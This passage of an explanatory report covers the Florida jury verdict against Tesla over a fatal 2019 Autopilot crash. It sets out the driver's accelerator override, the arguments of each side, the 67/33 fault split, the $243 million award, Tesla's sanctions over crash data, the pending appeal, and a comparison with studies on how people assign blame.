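The two sides disagreed about whether the edit changed anything else. Pressing the pedal may also have disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and its control over its speed. About a minute before the crash, the display had warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake. The car later detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 150 feet away.

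Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes another Tesla crash, in Texas. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before hitting a house. In the Florida crash, by contrast, both sides agreed that McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20% of the way and that Autopilot had stayed on.

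### What each side argued

Angulo and the representative of Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla. They had sued McGee separately, and Fortune (2025) reports that he settled, so he wasn't a defendant at the trial. The defence law firm WSHB notes that the plaintiffs didn't dispute McGee's inattention. They argued that Tesla had made it too easy for him to be inattentive.

They cited three missing features. Nothing in the car prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road, although the owner's manual said its automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car checked his attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera. It also didn't brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane.

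McGee's history supported the argument about attention. After repeated warnings, Autopilot locked out an inattentive driver, but only until the driver put the car into park and back into drive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, McGee had 23 such lockouts in the three months he owned the car. One was on the day of the crash, and he was a single chime away from another.

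The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust the car too much. McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Fortune, 2025).

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, because he had ignored or overridden every safety feature in the car. It said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver's foot was on the accelerator, and it pointed to its many warnings. It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that manufacturers would have a reason to leave such features out if they had to pay for the harm those reckless drivers caused.

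McGee's statements helped Tesla. He accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, and that the car wouldn't stop at stop signs. He also agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour.

But McGee had also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that this was one reason Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. In her view, McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely didn't automatically make him solely responsible.

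### What the jury decided

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the harm to the victims and their families at about $129 million, and Tesla's share of this was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. This brought the total to the $243 million reported in most accounts of the case.

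The jury rejected Tesla's argument that McGee's conduct made him the only cause of the crash. But the 67% of the blame it assigned him covers everything he did, including speeding, reaching for the phone and missing the stop sign, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the override, when he pressed the accelerator.

It is also unclear how much pressing the pedal contributed to the crash. Autopilot wouldn't have stopped for the sign at 45 mph either. But at 62 mph the car had nearly twice as much energy, which made a collision more dangerous, and pressing the pedal may have turned off braking that could have helped. However, one of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on.

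Judge Bloom also let the jury consider whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual that drivers read on the car's touchscreen. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes the verdict as resting on both defective design and inadequate warnings, but Tesla's 33% share of the blame isn't divided between the two.

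Judge Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial, so the jury didn't decide whether Tesla's marketing was unlawful. The jurors did hear statements about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Tesla argues that this evidence prejudiced them. There was no evidence that McGee, the driver, had seen Tesla's video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and he didn't think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

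The marketing may still have influenced the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), another group supporting Tesla, notes that the jury made no specific findings about how morally culpable Tesla was. The $200 million therefore can't be traced to any one of the design, the warnings or the advertising.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

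The case also shows why it matters who keeps the log of an edited action. Tesla kept the main record of what the car and the driver had each done, and it had a great deal to lose from that record. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla denied to the plaintiffs that certain crash data existed, but an outside researcher later recovered it. In October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

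### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July 2026 Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least reduce the punitive damages.

The override is still central to the defence. In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that ordinary drivers who are steering and accelerating don't expect the car to take control back. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane would cause some false alarms, and perhaps collisions from behind. That is a real drawback of the design the plaintiffs wanted. The argument about drivers' expectations fits the facts less well, because McGee was only partly driving. He may have had a hand on the wheel, as Tesla maintains,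 but according to the pretrial ruling the car was steering.

The percentage split may also affect the punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensatory damages. Washington Legal Foundation applies the cap to Tesla's share alone, which allows $127.71 million. The plaintiffs apply it to the full $129 million, which would allow $387 million and leave the award intact. If the court accepts the first method, assigning more fault to the person who overrode the machine will lower the cap on Tesla's punitive damages.

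### The verdict and the experiments

In the experiments and in the jury's verdict, people blamed the human more than the machine when both made mistakes, but they didn't excuse the machine.

Converting the ratings into shares of blame allows a closer comparison. When a machine drove and a human watched, the car or its maker received 44% of the combined blame in the first study and 46% in the second if the human failed to intervene. If the human intervened badly, it received 16% and 21%. Tesla's 33% falls between these two pairs of figures. The facts of the case also fall between the two scenarios, since McGee both failed to correct the car and made it go faster. The match could easily be a coincidence. Participants could give both drivers high ratings, whereas percentages of fault have to add up to 100.

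The forecast by Awad and colleagues was less accurate. The jury did put most of the fault on the driver, but a $243 million award was not the lenient treatment of manufacturers that they feared. The experiments had no equivalent of punitive damages, and their participants knew nothing about missing features, 23 lockouts or a chief executive's promises. The legal question was also different. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect in Tesla's design or warnings had helped to cause the crash, but not that Tesla deserved blame for it.

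A different jury could reasonably have chosen another split. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury assigned Tesla none of the blame. In the Florida case the victims were bystanders, which may have made jurors less willing to leave the whole loss with a careless driver.

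Few juries decide these cases, because Tesla usually settles. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a settlement over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could decide the question about marketing, which Judge Bloom had removed from the Florida trial.
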